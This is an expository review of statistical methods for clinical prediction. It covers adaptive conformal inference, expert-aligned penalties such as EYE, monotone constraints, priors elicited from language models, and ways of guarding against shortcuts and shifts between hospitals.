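The alternative is to let the outcomes correct the sets. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) make no assumption at all about how the data change. They build each set with a working error rate, αₜ for patient t, and update it when the outcome is known:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target, errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true outcome and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target of 0.1 and a step of 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which makes later sets larger. Each success raises it by 0.0005. One miss cancels nine successes, so the rate stays level only if one set in ten misses.

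The working rate can't run away. Once it falls below 0 the set contains every label and can't miss, and once it rises above 1 the set is empty and has to miss, so the next step always brings it back. It follows that after T patients the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

where α₁ is the starting rate. With these settings and a start at 0.1, the bound is 181/T, so it takes 18,100 patients to guarantee an error rate within one percentage point of the target. A ward that makes 100 predictions a month would need 15 years. A step of 0.05 cuts the number to 1,900, but the sets then swing more between too large and too small. These are worst cases, and the method usually settles sooner.

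Gibbs and Candès tried the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. It stayed close to its 90% target throughout, including for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when sets with a fixed error rate failed. The stock market suits the method because outcomes are public within a day and the forecaster doesn't affect them.

Hospitals have neither advantage. Each update to a model of 30-day mortality has to wait a month, and the hospital may lose contact with patients who go home. Many patients are never tested for *C. difficile*, so the hospital doesn't know whether their prediction sets were right. Staff also act on predictions. If a nurse sees the set "infected soon", stops the antibiotic and prevents the infection, the method records a miss and makes the next patients' sets larger, even though the warning worked.

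Even with perfect records, the method guarantees coverage only on average over the sequence of patients. It can reach 90% by alternating between stretches of misses and stretches in which it lists every label. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, found a similar problem in supply-chain data from the Covid-19 pandemic. The adaptive method recovered average coverage under severe shift, but its sets became much less informative. For a yes-or-no outcome, a less informative set contains both answers.

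## Does agreement with experts cost accuracy, and what if the experts are wrong?

A hospital that makes its model favour established risk factors may lose some accuracy. The 2018 definition of a credible model allows no significant loss, and Wang and colleagues used two sets of hospital records to test whether the EYE penalty meets that condition. They also tested the penalty with a bad list of risk factors, which is the harder problem because a hospital won't know that its list is bad.

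### Two clinical tests of the EYE penalty

The larger test used 143,602 adult admissions to an American academic hospital between 2010 and 2015. It excluded patients who went home or tested positive for *C. difficile* before their third day, so that it covered only infections that began in the hospital. Of the patients included, 1.09% later had a positive laboratory test. The model estimated each patient's risk every day, and a patient counted as high-risk if any estimate crossed the alarm threshold. The test set was the latest year of records.

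The smaller test used 4,000 intensive-care stays from a public competition run by PhysioNet, an archive of medical data. The model used the first 48 hours of each stay to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. It had 130 features, 16 of them known, and was tested on a random quarter of the stays.

For each penalty, Wang and colleagues trained models at many settings, discarded those significantly less accurate than the best one on validation data, and kept the sparsest of the rest. In the table, average precision measures how highly a model ranks the known features.

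| Model | Infection: average precision | Infection: AUC | Death: average precision | Death: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EYE | 0.204 | 0.753 | 0.671 | 0.815 |
| Weighted LASSO | 0.033 | 0.764 | 0.300 | 0.810 |
| Weighted ridge | 0.031 | 0.768 | 0.209 | 0.810 |
| LASSO | 0.032 | 0.760 | 0.131 | 0.823 |
| Elastic net | 0.031 | 0.754 | 0.153 | 0.818 |
| Known features only | 1 | 0.598 | 1 | 0.754 |
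| EYE with a shuffled list | 0.031 | 0.748 | 0.589 | 0.792 |

The EYE model's AUC was 0.015 below that of the best competing model for infections and 0.008 below for deaths. Out of 1,000 pairs of one infected and one uninfected patient, EYE ranked the infected patient higher in 753 and weighted ridge did so in 768. Wang and colleagues describe EYE as performing on par with the others. The loss is small, but they published no confidence intervals for these scores, so it isn't clear whether EYE met their own criterion of no significant difference.

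The gain in agreement was large. EYE's average precision on infections was 0.204, about six times the next best score of 0.033, though Wang and colleagues call it an order of magnitude higher. For deaths, its average precision was a little over twice the next best, as they report.

The models other than EYE scored surprisingly low on infections, between 0.031 and 0.033. A model that ranked all 264 known features below every other feature would score about 0.028, so these models gave most established risk factors less weight than almost anything else in the record. Even in EYE, only about 95 of the 4,739 features had at least 1% of the largest weight. At least 169 of the known features therefore had almost no weight, so the penalty didn't force all the known features into the model.

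Restricting the model to the experts' features reduced accuracy much more, lowering the AUC to 0.598 for infections and 0.754 for deaths. The infection figure may understate how well the risk factors can predict, because only about ten of the 264 had more than negligible weight in that model, which suggests a poor fit. Still, in both tests, accuracy fell only a little when the model favoured the experts' list and much more when it excluded everything else.

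### What a wrong list does

To imitate mistaken experts, Wang and colleagues randomly shuffled which features were marked as known. The AUC for infections fell only from 0.753 to 0.748. For deaths it fell from 0.815 to 0.792, which is 0.031 below LASSO, a method that doesn't use these marks. They conclude that a wrong expert does not worsen performance. The infection result supports this better than the death result, although chance could explain part of the gap for deaths in a test set of 1,000 patients.

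The shuffled list also produced an average precision of 0.589 for deaths, nearly as high as the real list did. Wang and colleagues suspect that the known and unknown features are so highly correlated that both sets predict well. They don't specify whether they scored this model against the real list or the shuffled one, but their explanation makes most sense for the shuffled list. In that case, the model gave its largest weights to whichever features were marked, and the data were too ambiguous to prevent it.

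A random list is also a fairly harmless kind of mistake, because the data can overrule a mark on a feature that predicts nothing. An expert is more likely to mark a plausible feature that is merely correlated with the one that matters. Wang and colleagues designed a simulation to cover wrong experts, but it never includes this mistake. In each of 100 runs, they did the following:

1. They created about ten groups of about 20 features, with a correlation of 0.95 inside each group and none between groups.
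2. They drew a total weight for each group from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. They marked each feature as known or unknown by the equivalent of a coin toss.
4. They divided each group's total weight equally among its marked features. If the total was 3 and two of three features had marks, those two each had a true weight of 1.5 and the third had 0.
5. They generated 5,000 cases from these true weights and trained a model with each penalty.

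EYE came closest to the target weights. Its symmetric KL divergence, summed over the groups, was 0.44, compared with 0.93 for weighted LASSO and 2.48 for LASSO. Average AUC was between 0.893 and 0.900 for every method. Wang and colleagues took this to confirm that EYE "is able to recover from the expert's mistakes".

The only mistake the simulated experts could make was to mark features in a group that hardly mattered. This was uncommon, since a group's total weight falls within 0.1 of zero only about 8% of the time. The EYE penalty relies on experts to choose between correlated features, but the simulated experts never chose the wrong one, because the true weight in each group always belonged to the marked features.

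A small example shows what that mistake would do. Suppose two feature columns of length 1 have a correlation of 0.95, and the outcome equals one of them. Least squares with nλ = 0.1 gives the following weights.

| Method | Weight on the right feature | Weight on the wrong feature |
|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 0.90 | 0 |
| EYE, expert marks the right feature | 0.90 | 0 |
| EYE, expert marks the wrong feature | 0.32 | 0.56 |

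With the wrong mark, the model puts most of the weight on a feature that has no effect. But its predictions still have a 0.98 correlation with the outcome, so a developer who looked only at how it ranks patients would barely notice the problem.

When two features match exactly, marking the wrong one does not reduce accuracy. If someone in the invented hospital marked the storage code instead of the antibiotic, EYE would move all the weight to the code without changing the held-out AUC.

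### Constraints on a prostate cancer model

With monotone constraints, experts specify the direction of a feature's effect rather than list the important features. Vallon and colleagues measured how such constraints affect accuracy, using the records of 85,432 American prostate cancer patients who were diagnosed in 2004 and 2005 and whose first treatment was surgery or radiotherapy. Their models used 23 features to predict whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment, and 74.9% of the patients were.

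Five clinicians answered a survey about how an increase in each feature would affect survival if the others stayed the same. The researchers identified the features that a majority agreed always affected survival in one direction, then discussed them with their main clinical collaborator. They chose nine features that should lower predicted survival as they rise: age, a score for other illnesses, four measures of cancer stage, two grades of how abnormal the tumour cells look, and the blood level of PSA, a protein made by the prostate.

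They trained XGBoost models with and without the nine constraints on 68,345 patients and tested them on the other 17,087. The AUC was 0.77 for both. Without constraints, average predicted survival went up and down as tumour stage, PSA or one of the cell grades increased, even at values that many patients shared, so a shortage of data wasn't the only cause. With constraints, average predicted survival moved only in the expected direction.

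Vallon and colleagues then repeated the comparison at 18 smaller training set sizes, from 100 to 8,000 patients, drawing 300 random samples at each size. The constrained models performed better with 100 or 200 patients, and the two kinds performed about equally with more.

The constraints might have been harmless only because a flexible model can fit the data well under almost any rule. To check this, the researchers reversed all nine constraints, so that predicted survival could never fall as age or cancer stage rose. The models with reversed constraints did significantly worse than the unconstrained ones at every training size.

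### Why sound constraints cost so little

Underspecification predicts this pattern. A requirement needn't reduce accuracy if F*, the set of models with close to the lowest possible error, contains models that meet it. Older patients and those with more advanced cancer tend to die sooner, so F* contains models that follow the clinicians' rules, and the constraints don't reduce accuracy.

With 100 patients, many erratic curves fit the training data by chance. The constraints rule out most of these curves, so the constrained model predicts better. With more patients, the data alone rule out the worst ones, so the advantage disappears.

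The reversed constraints reduce accuracy because no model in F* obeys them. If predicted survival can't fall with age, the best a model can usually do is ignore age. So with enough data, a constraint in the wrong direction reduces accuracy no more than removing the feature would. Vallon and colleagues reversed nine constraints at once, including those on age and stage, so they measured something close to the worst case. They didn't test the more likely situation in which the clinicians are right about eight features and wrong about one.

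With underspecification, models with equal AUCs should also keep giving different predictions for individual patients. Vallon and colleagues compared the constrained and unconstrained models' predictions for the same patients and found that the gap narrowed as the training sets grew but levelled off above zero. They mention that the erratic curves could also arise because a flexible model trained on many patients can learn small distortions in the data.

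A constraint can leave accuracy intact even when the data contradict it, provided the contradiction is weak. In the bladder cancer study by Abbas and colleagues, the constraints overrode a pattern in the data without lowering the AUC. The constrained model's AUC of 0.723 was not significantly different from the 0.713 of a logistic regression, and was well above the 0.628 of a published risk score from the European cancer research organisation EORTC. Koklev draws a similar conclusion from models of loan default, where constraints generally reduce accuracy only slightly when they reflect sound knowledge but can reduce it a lot when they don't.

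A constraint can be wrong even if it doesn't reduce accuracy. In the invented hospital, a rule that forbids any weight on the antibiotic would leave the AUC unchanged, because the model can use the storage code instead. The accuracy of the prostate model shows that the clinicians' rules are compatible with the data, but the reason to prefer those rules to the erratic curves has to come from medicine.

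### When advice from a language model helps

A language model can assess thousands of features in minutes, which would remove much of the work of compiling an expert list. Statisticians usually treat its advice as a prior, a starting belief about each weight that the data then revise. The advice consists of a likely value for the weight and a standard deviation, τ, for the uncertainty in that value. Let δ be the distance between the suggested value and the true weight.

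For uncorrelated features on a standard scale, n observations and noise with variance σ², there is an exact condition for the advice to help. The revised estimate has an expected squared error no larger than that of ordinary least squares whenever

n(δ² − 2τ²) ≤ σ²

If the advice is off by less than about 1.4 times its stated uncertainty τ, the left side is negative and the advice helps at any sample size. Otherwise it helps only while data are scarce. Whether advice helps therefore depends on how accurately its uncertainty is stated as well as on how good the guess is. With σ² = 1 and τ = 0.3, advice that is off by 0.4 always helps, advice that is off by 0.5 helps up to 14 observations, and advice that is off by 1 does harm from the second observation on.

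Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, used this condition as a reference point for auditing real advice from two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They asked each model for a value and a standard deviation for every weight in several regression problems. They compared the results with those of priors centred on zero, which initially assume that no feature has an effect. With 20 training cases, the advice reduced the error by 5.8% on New York housing data from 2026, too recent for the models to have seen in training. It helped slightly on two other benchmarks.

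On a fourth dataset, real Californian house prices, the average error was 2.16 with Claude's advice and 1.73 with the best of the other priors. A few extreme test cases caused most of that gap. On test cases within the range of the training data, Claude's advice gave the lowest error.

Another test used a standard breast cancer dataset. With 20 cases, Claude's advice lowered the log loss, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, from 0.279 to 0.247. The gain had disappeared by 80 cases, and Gemini's advice made the predictions worse.

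The stated uncertainties were unreliable. Depending on the problem, the ranges they implied contained between 10% and 100% of the true weights. The average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single answer, because the errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, reworded questions and the two companies' models. A method that treats the 20 answers as independent experts therefore reports less uncertainty with each answer, even though the error remains.

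Much of the shared error arose because the language models' answers described how each feature relates to the outcome on its own. A regression weight measures a feature's effect with the others held fixed, and the two can be very different when features are correlated. For example, if the invented hospital recorded antibiotic doses ordered and doses given separately, a language model could reasonably suggest a weight of 1.1 for each, even though the two weights should add up to 1.1. Correlated features are therefore a problem for language models too, and they are the features for which advice matters most to the EYE penalty.

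### Advice that depends on names

Language models give this advice without seeing the patients, so it has to come from the names and descriptions of the features. When Zou and Liu replaced the names with labels such as "feature_1", Claude gave no useful advice, suggesting a weight of 0 with a standard deviation of 1 every time.

Misleading names can lead a language model to choose the wrong features. In *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, Memar, Wang and Agah (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the names and summary statistics of features and asked it to choose a subset. In one condition, they attached each name to the wrong column. On a house-price dataset, this cut the share of variance explained by the selected features from 89% to 54%. The model still chose some of the same names, but it chose none of the columns it had chosen with the correct names. The effect depended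 on the dataset, and on average across the three regression problems, shuffled names did slightly less damage than meaningless labels. The same could happen in a hospital if a field called "antibiotic given" held an order that staff had later cancelled.

Ordinary statistical methods, which use the outcome data, chose better features than the small language models. Memar and colleagues let each method keep about a third of the features in three classification tasks. The AUC was 0.89 when XGBoost ranked the features and 0.80 when a version of Qwen fine-tuned for the task did. A larger open model, Llama-3.3-70B, reached 0.88 but kept 61% of the features. These language models were well behind the best available in 2026, so the comparison is weak evidence of what current ones can do.

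In *REACT-LLM*, an older clinical benchmark (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025), 15 language models predicted seven outcomes for intensive-care patients directly from their records. Conventional models trained on patient data beat them in almost every comparison. For death in hospital, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.91 and the best language model 0.87. The language models also listed the likely causes of each outcome and then predicted using only those features. For Gemini Pro, the average AUC on the main dataset was 0.656 with its own list and 0.657 with every feature. Leaving out the other features therefore made almost no difference to Gemini Pro, but a model trained on the records might still have used them.

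### Letting the data overrule the advice

The usual safeguard is to use the data to determine how much weight the advice gets. Skinner and colleagues do this by assigning substantial prior probability to the language model's grades being useless. Their earlier simulations showed why this is needed. With mediocre grades and 100 cases, LLM-Lasso, which builds the grades into its penalty, selected 36% of the irrelevant features with the top grade and none of the relevant features with the bottom grade.

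Their kidney-injury test used unpublished records of heart-surgery patients, which the language model can't have memorised, in five groups of 163 to 265 patients with more than 1,000 features each. Their method reduced prediction error by about 5% on average, and the gain tended to be larger with fewer patients. The same statistical method did worse than with no advice in all five groups when the language model gave the probability that each feature belonged in the prediction model, instead of a grade from 1 to 5.

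Zou and Liu estimate τ from the data instead of having the language model set it. They choose the value that makes the observed outcomes most probable, so if the outcomes are far from what the advice implies, τ grows and the advice has less influence. This cut the harm from wrong advice, measured against a prior centred on zero with a variance of 1, to about a quarter of what it had been.

They then tested the approach on 18 further problems chosen by a fixed rule. The advice helped on six and hurt on four. An all-or-nothing test of whether to use the advice accepted a harmful prior. Mixing the advice with a neutral prior, weighting each by how well it explained the data, was safer and kept the extra error within 7.5% on every problem.

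Another safeguard works with many kinds of model at once. Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors*, start with a language model's relevance score for each feature and proceed as follows:

1. Raise each score to a power α of 0, 1 or 2. A power of 0 makes all the scores equal, so the advice has no effect.
2. Use the results to steer several kinds of model, including LASSO and XGBoost. In LASSO, for example, a feature with a high score gets a smaller penalty.
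3. Split the training data into parts and predict each part with models trained on the others.
4. Find the weighted average of all the models that makes the smallest error in these predictions. The weights can't be negative.
5. Retrain every model on all the data and combine their predictions with those weights.

If the advice is bad, the models with α = 0 should receive most of the weight. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the combined model does no worse than the best possible weighted average, apart from an error term proportional to √(K log(LK/q)/n). K is the number of parts, L is the number of candidate models, n is the number of cases and q is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With K = 5, L = 20 and q = 0.05, the square root is 0.06 for 10,000 cases but 0.45 for 189. The guarantee is weakest for small datasets, where advice is most useful.

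The experiments are more reassuring than the guarantee. On a dataset of 189 leukaemia patients with 1,000 features, adding the advice reduced classification error by 26%. On the seven other datasets, the reduction ranged from zero to about 5%. When Zhang and colleagues inverted the scores, so that the advice favoured the least relevant features, the combined model did about as well as with no advice.

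These safeguards all depend on data that can contradict the advice. Such data is scarce for rare diseases, where researchers are already turning to language models. *Large language models as synthetic clinical experts to inform longitudinal rare-disease modeling* (2026) describes using a language model to label written descriptions of patients, then training a second model on the labels. The researchers warn that the labels depend on the prompt, the definitions and the choice of language model, and they recommend careful auditing before clinical use.

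Even plentiful data can't correct every error. Suppose a language model mistakes "storage code B" for a drug name and scores it higher than the antibiotic. Because the two inputs match in every record, the procedure couldn't detect the bad advice from the data, however many patients the hospital added.

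## Does agreement with experts help a model survive distribution shift?

Correlations can break over time, and Wang and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a model built on established risk factors may lose less performance when they do. They did not test this conjecture. The most relevant evidence is from their infection data, where the test patients came from the latest year of records. The EYE model ranked those patients slightly less well than the best competing model. This is only weak evidence against the conjecture, because nothing shows that an important correlation had broken by then.

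A direct test needs a shortcut that works in training and then stops working. Wang, Jabbour and colleagues set up several such tests in *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts* (2022). They also extended the EYE penalty to images, where experts can't mark single pixels as risk factors.

### Known concepts, unknown concepts and a shortcut

Their example is a network that grades knee arthritis from X-rays. Suppose staff use a mobile scanner for patients who have trouble walking. The network may learn to rely on traces the scanner leaves in the image rather than on the joint itself. It will then fail at a clinic that uses a different scanner.

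Wang and colleagues draw this as a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Besides the image X and the outcome Y (here, the severity of the arthritis), it contains:

- C, the known concepts. A concept is a property that means something to people and that a model infers from the raw input, such as a bone spur.
- U, the unknown concepts, which bear on the outcome although no expert has listed them.
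- S, the shortcut, here the type of scanner.

The scanner affects only the parts of the image that are irrelevant to the diagnosis. C and U have a stable relation to Y, while S happens to correlate with C, and perhaps with U, in the training data.

The developer doesn't need to know what S is, but has to make two assumptions about C. One is that the shortcut doesn't affect the known concepts. For example, using a different scanner doesn't change whether a patient has a bone spur. The other is that the shortcut is redundant given the known concepts, so that among patients with the same listed signs, the scanner type doesn't help to predict severity. Checking either assumption requires knowing S.

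With such concepts, a developer could predict from C alone. This design, a concept bottleneck model, avoids relying on the scanner but also can't use U. Wang and colleagues think U matters in medicine because clinicians correctly identify the cause of acute respiratory failure only about 70% of the time, and networks have done better. One network learned to recognise flare-ups of chronic obstructive lung disease partly from a "saber-sheath" trachea, a windpipe narrowed from side to side. Most clinicians asked to list signs would name over-inflated lungs but not the narrowed windpipe.

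### What goes wrong when the scanner changes

Suppose severity is Y = C + U, where C is +1 if the patient has a bone spur and −1 if not, and U is +1 if the patient has an unlisted sign and −1 if not. Let S be +1 for the mobile scanner and −1 for a fixed one. In the training data, every patient with a spur had the mobile scanner and every patient without one had a fixed scanner, so C = S.

A linear model fits these data perfectly with a weight of 1 − t on the spur, 1 on the unlisted sign and t on the scanner, whatever t is. If the training procedure picks the weights with the smallest sum of squares, t is 0.5 and the model is

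prediction = 0.5C + U + 0.5S

A patient with both signs has a severity of 2, and the model predicts 2 if the mobile scanner took the image. At a clinic with a fixed scanner, S is −1 and the prediction falls to 0.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.

Wang and colleagues propose two remedies. The simpler one, the residual method, fits a model on C alone, trains a second model on the whole image to predict the first model's error, and adds the two outputs. If U is unrelated to C and S, the first model predicts C and its error is exactly U. The scanner carries no information about U, so the second model gives it no weight, and the total is C + U.

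This breaks down when the unlisted sign correlates with the scanner. Suppose 80% of patients with a spur also have the unlisted sign, and 80% of those without a spur lack it, which makes the correlation 0.6. The C model now credits the spur with part of the unlisted sign's effect and fits 1.6C. The remaining error is U − 0.6C. Because C and S are identical in training, the next model can express −0.6C through either of them, and the smallest weights split it evenly. The total is

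prediction = 1.3C + U − 0.3S

With the fixed scanner, the same patient gets 1.3 + 1 + 0.3 = 2.6. The model still applies the scanner correction it learned, even though this clinic doesn't need it.

| Method | Prediction with the fixed scanner, U unrelated to S | The same, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | 1 | 1 |
| Known concepts alone | 1 | 1.6 |
| Residual method | 2 | 2.6 |
| EYE penalty on concepts | 2 | 2 |
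| True severity | 2 | 2 |

The model that uses only known concepts gives the same answer with either scanner, so the shift doesn't make it less accurate, but it was already wrong in the training clinic.

### Moving the EYE penalty from features to concepts

The last method in the table uses a single model. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the known concepts plus a weighted sum of the features in the last layer of an ordinary network. Those features may reflect U, S or both. The EYE penalty on the two sets of weights is still a + √(a² + b²), where a is the sum of the absolute weights on the network's features and b is the square root of the summed squares of the weights on the known concepts.

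In the example, U and S both fall on the expensive side. The perfectly fitting models have a penalty of

(1 + |t|) + √((1 + |t|)² + (1 − t)²)

This is 3.08 for the ordinary fit with t = 0.5 and 3.14 for the residual method's answer with t = −0.3. It is smallest, at 2.41, when t is 0 and the scanner has no weight. The unlisted sign keeps its weight because the model would fit worse without it.

Wang and colleagues proved that the method recovers the true weights of a linear model when C and S are perfectly correlated, even if U correlates with S. Any positive penalty shrinks the weights a little, so the recovery is exact only as the penalty's strength λ approaches zero. The result also covers a narrow case. If C and S correlate less than perfectly and S isn't a combination of C and U, an ordinary linear model with enough data finds the right weights too. Real networks are nonlinear and trained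 on finite data, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

A small λ lets the model use the shortcut, and a very large one removes U as well. Wang and colleagues choose the largest λ at which accuracy on validation data is not statistically worse than the ordinary network's, judged by a 95% bootstrap interval. This follows the 2018 idea that a model should agree with experts as far as it can without losing accuracy. The rule requires no data from the new clinic.

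But the validation data contain the shortcut too. If the scanner predicts severity better than the listed signs alone, a model that ignores the scanner will score worse on those data, and the rule will reject that model. The rule therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the shortcut is redundant.

### Birds in noisy photographs

The cleanest experiment uses 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, which people had labelled with attributes such as beak colour. Wang and colleagues trained a network to predict the attributes and used its predictions as C. The shortcut was the amount of random noise they added to each photograph, to imitate the difficulty of photographing some species in the wild. They chose one of ten noise levels for each photograph based on the species predicted by a model that used only the attributes. The noise therefore indicated the species group but added no information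 beyond the attributes.

All the models were trained on noisy photographs. The table gives their accuracy on test photographs with the same noise pattern and on clean ones.

| Model | Biased test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 75.7% | 55.8% |
| Concepts alone | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Concepts and image, no penalty | 76.0% | 69.7% |
| Residual method | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| EYE on concepts | 76.0% | 75.2% |

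The ordinary network's accuracy fell almost 20 points when the noise was removed, while the EYE model's fell less than one. The 95% intervals are about two and a half points wide, so the difference between the EYE and residual methods could be due to chance, but their lead over the others on clean photographs is unlikely to be. Much of the benefit came from supplying the concepts, which alone raised accuracy on clean photographs by 13.9 points. The penalty added 5.5 more.

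Wang's dissertation gives direct evidence on the 2018 conjecture. Among penalties weak enough to leave accuracy on the biased photographs unchanged, a stronger penalty always gave higher accuracy on the clean ones, so relying more on the listed attributes did make the model more robust.

The EYE and residual methods often kept their lead when the researchers broke the methods' assumptions. When the attribute network learned from biased photographs, they still led unless the bias was total. They also led when the researchers replaced many of the concepts with random numbers, as long as some real concepts remained. Their results differed when the researchers tied the noise to the true species, so that it carried information beyond the attributes. The EYE model still beat the ordinary network on clean photographs, but the residual method sometimes did worse than the ordinary network.

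### Chest X-rays and intensive care

In the medical experiment, models predicted edema, excess fluid in the lungs, from about 107,500 chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. Wang and colleagues discarded some of the women with edema and some of the men without it, until the correlation between being male and having edema reached 0.65. They then tested the models on sets in which the correlation ranged from 1 to −1.

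Every model got worse as the correlation reversed. Sex provides information about edema that the known concepts don't, so the redundancy assumption fails. The EYE model did best across the whole range. It beat the ordinary network by the most when the correlation had reversed, and the model using concepts alone by the most when the test set resembled the training data.

Wang's dissertation repeats the experiment with stronger shortcuts, at training correlations from 0.70 to 1. The EYE model again performed best when the test data were close to the training data, but the model limited to the known concepts performed best when the two were very different. A likely explanation is that the rule for choosing λ required the EYE model to match the ordinary network on data where sex was a strong predictor, while the concepts-only model did not have to meet this requirement.

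The "concepts" in this experiment also didn't come directly from expert knowledge. They were the 2,048 numbers in the last layer of a network that had learned to detect an enlarged heart, a condition that can accompany edema. The experts contributed only the choice of a related task. Wang and colleagues showed that sex had almost no correlation with the enlarged-heart labels (−0.025), so relying on sex would have done little to help that network predict them. The 2,048 numbers may still contain some information about sex.

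An intensive-care experiment in the dissertation is closer to the original credible models. It uses the PhysioNet data on deaths in hospital, and C consists of the 15 variables of the severity score and age. Wang defined the shortcuts as all other features whose correlation with C exceeded a threshold, and set them to zero in the test data. The EYE model beat every rival when the threshold was high, but came second to the model that used only the concepts when the threshold was lower. The residual method had trouble beating the ordinary models because many of the remaining features correlated with the shortcuts.

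This experiment favours the EYE penalty by design, since it disables exactly the features that the penalty discourages. It shows that a model that avoids stand-ins for known risk factors will survive the loss of the stand-ins. It doesn't measure how often hospitals lose the stand-ins, as opposed to the risk factors themselves.

### Better-looking explanations

Gradient and rationale penalties, which push a network's explanations towards evidence that people have marked, could offer similar protection. If a network's explanation moves from the scanner marks to the joint, its predictions should stay accurate on images from a new scanner. Dembinsky and colleagues examined whether this happens.

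The researchers placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and trained networks to name the garment. They added one of three shortcuts to the images: a coloured square in the corner, a particular type of background, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. To measure how well a network performed without its shortcut, they used images with a random shortcut, which matched the garment only 10% of the time because there were ten kinds of garment.

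Two of the training methods act on the explanation, one by penalising importance scores outside the garment and the other by matching the map of scores to the garment's outline. Two others change the training images. One adds copies that show only the garment, and the other discourages confident answers on copies without the garment.

The methods that act on explanations improved the explanations much more than the accuracy, which rose by at most 1.6 points on average when the shortcuts were random. Adding garment-only copies raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but did less to improve how the explanations looked.

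To find out what the networks relied on, the researchers tested them on the garment alone and on the shortcut alone, then subtracted the shortcut accuracy from the garment accuracy. A network that scores 60% on garments and 75% on coloured squares would have a preference of −15 points. Garment-only copies shifted this preference towards the garment most reliably. The explanation methods shifted it less, and less consistently.

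The apparent improvement also depended on the explanation method used to measure it. The networks were trained with plain gradients as the explanation, and their explanations improved most under gradient-based methods. Gains were weaker under methods that cover up parts of the image or fit a simpler model around each prediction, such as LIME and SHAP. An auditor who uses SHAP may therefore see much less progress than a developer who uses gradients.

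In one case, the researchers combined all four methods on images with the strongest coloured-square shortcut. Accuracy rose, reliance on the square fell, and the explanations shifted to the garment. But when the researchers altered pixels in order of their supposed importance, the explanations predicted the network's reactions less well than before. Dembinsky and colleagues think the training changed the explanations more than it changed the network.

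Even the modest accuracy gains are optimistic, because the researchers chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on the random-shortcut images and then reported that same accuracy. A hospital has no such images before the shift occurs. Wang and colleagues' rule for choosing λ needs only data from the original setting, so their results are a fairer guide to practice.

The tinted images were the hardest to fix, because cutting out the garment doesn't remove a tint that also covers the garment. Patient sex in a chest X-ray is probably more like a tint than a square in the corner. All the images were artificial, so we don't yet know how the methods compare on natural shortcuts.

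### Penalising overlap with a known shortcut

Instead of marking the evidence, a developer can name the shortcut. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, train two networks side by side. One predicts the label, such as a dog's breed, and the other predicts the confounder, such as the background. Both produce a heat map with Grad-CAM, a method that weights the patterns in a network's last convolutional layer by their effect on the output. The training objective is

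label error + λ₁ × confounder error + λ₂ × similarity of the two heat maps

The similarity term pushes the breed network away from the areas that reveal the background.

On the harder of two tests with artificial dog pictures, the backgrounds of the breeds changed between training and testing. Accuracy on the worst-off combination of breed and background was 66.3%, compared with 54.9% for ordinary training. The result varied by about 9 points across three runs. It also depended on how the researchers measured the similarity of the heat maps. Two of the five measures they kept for this test did clearly better than ordinary training, and the other three did no better or worse. On the easier test, GroupDRO, which concentrates on the worst-off group and uses no explanations, did best, by about 2 points.

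How the training data were sampled mattered at least as much as the heat maps. The method draws equally from every combination of label and confounder, which by itself removes the correlation between them. In a screening run on pictures of water birds and land birds, the best-performing measure reached 86% on the worst-off group of validation images with balanced sampling and 53% without it. GroupDRO uses the same sampling, so the method's lead over GroupDRO is the fairest estimate of what the heat maps add. That lead was about 12 points on the hard dog pictures and 1.5 points on the birds.

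Medina and colleagues used no clinical data. Their approach also assumes that the shortcut and the real evidence occupy different parts of the image. If they overlap, the penalty could push the network away from the evidence as well.

### Training for invariance across hospitals

Hospitals can also try to find shortcuts by comparing their data, without expert marks. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, assume that a patient's record reflects both physiology and local practice, and that only physiology determines the outcome. If so, a model should discard whatever in the record reveals which hospital it came from.

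Their network first turns a record into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the patient. A prediction layer uses the embedding to estimate the outcome, and a separate classifier uses it to guess the hospital. The full objective for the network is

prediction error + γ × disagreement between hospitals − λ × hospital classifier's error

Training improves the classifier's guesses while adjusting the network to make them worse. The disagreement term sums the squared differences between the best outcome weights fitted separately for each hospital. It favors embeddings from which the same weights work at every hospital.

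Zhang and Li used records from four hospital systems to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and deterioration within 48 hours. They trained on three of the systems and tested on the fourth.

| Model | AUC, training hospitals | AUC, new hospital | Calibration error, training hospitals | Calibration error, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.865 | 0.819 | 0.031 | 0.055 |
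| Invariance training | 0.867 | 0.842 | 0.027 | 0.039 |

At the new hospital, invariance training raised the AUC by 2.3 points and cut the calibration error by 29%. The drop in AUC from the training hospitals to the new one shrank from 0.046 to 0.025. The calibration error was still higher than the ordinary model's at the training hospitals. The hospital classifier alone (AUC 0.834) and the disagreement term alone (0.831) each gave about half the AUC gain.

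A simple classifier correctly guessed the hospital 72% of the time from the ordinary model's embeddings and 40% of the time from the invariant ones. Chance would be 33% if it was choosing among three training hospitals of equal size.

These figures come from one held-out hospital, and Zhang and Li give no confidence intervals or breakdown by outcome. Results on images also call for caution. Medina and colleagues tested a method closely related to each component. On the bird pictures, both methods reached about 85% accuracy for the worst-off group, compared with 24% for ordinary training. On the hard dog pictures, the method related to the hospital classifier did no better than ordinary training, and the one related to the disagreement term did much worse, at 35% compared with 55%.

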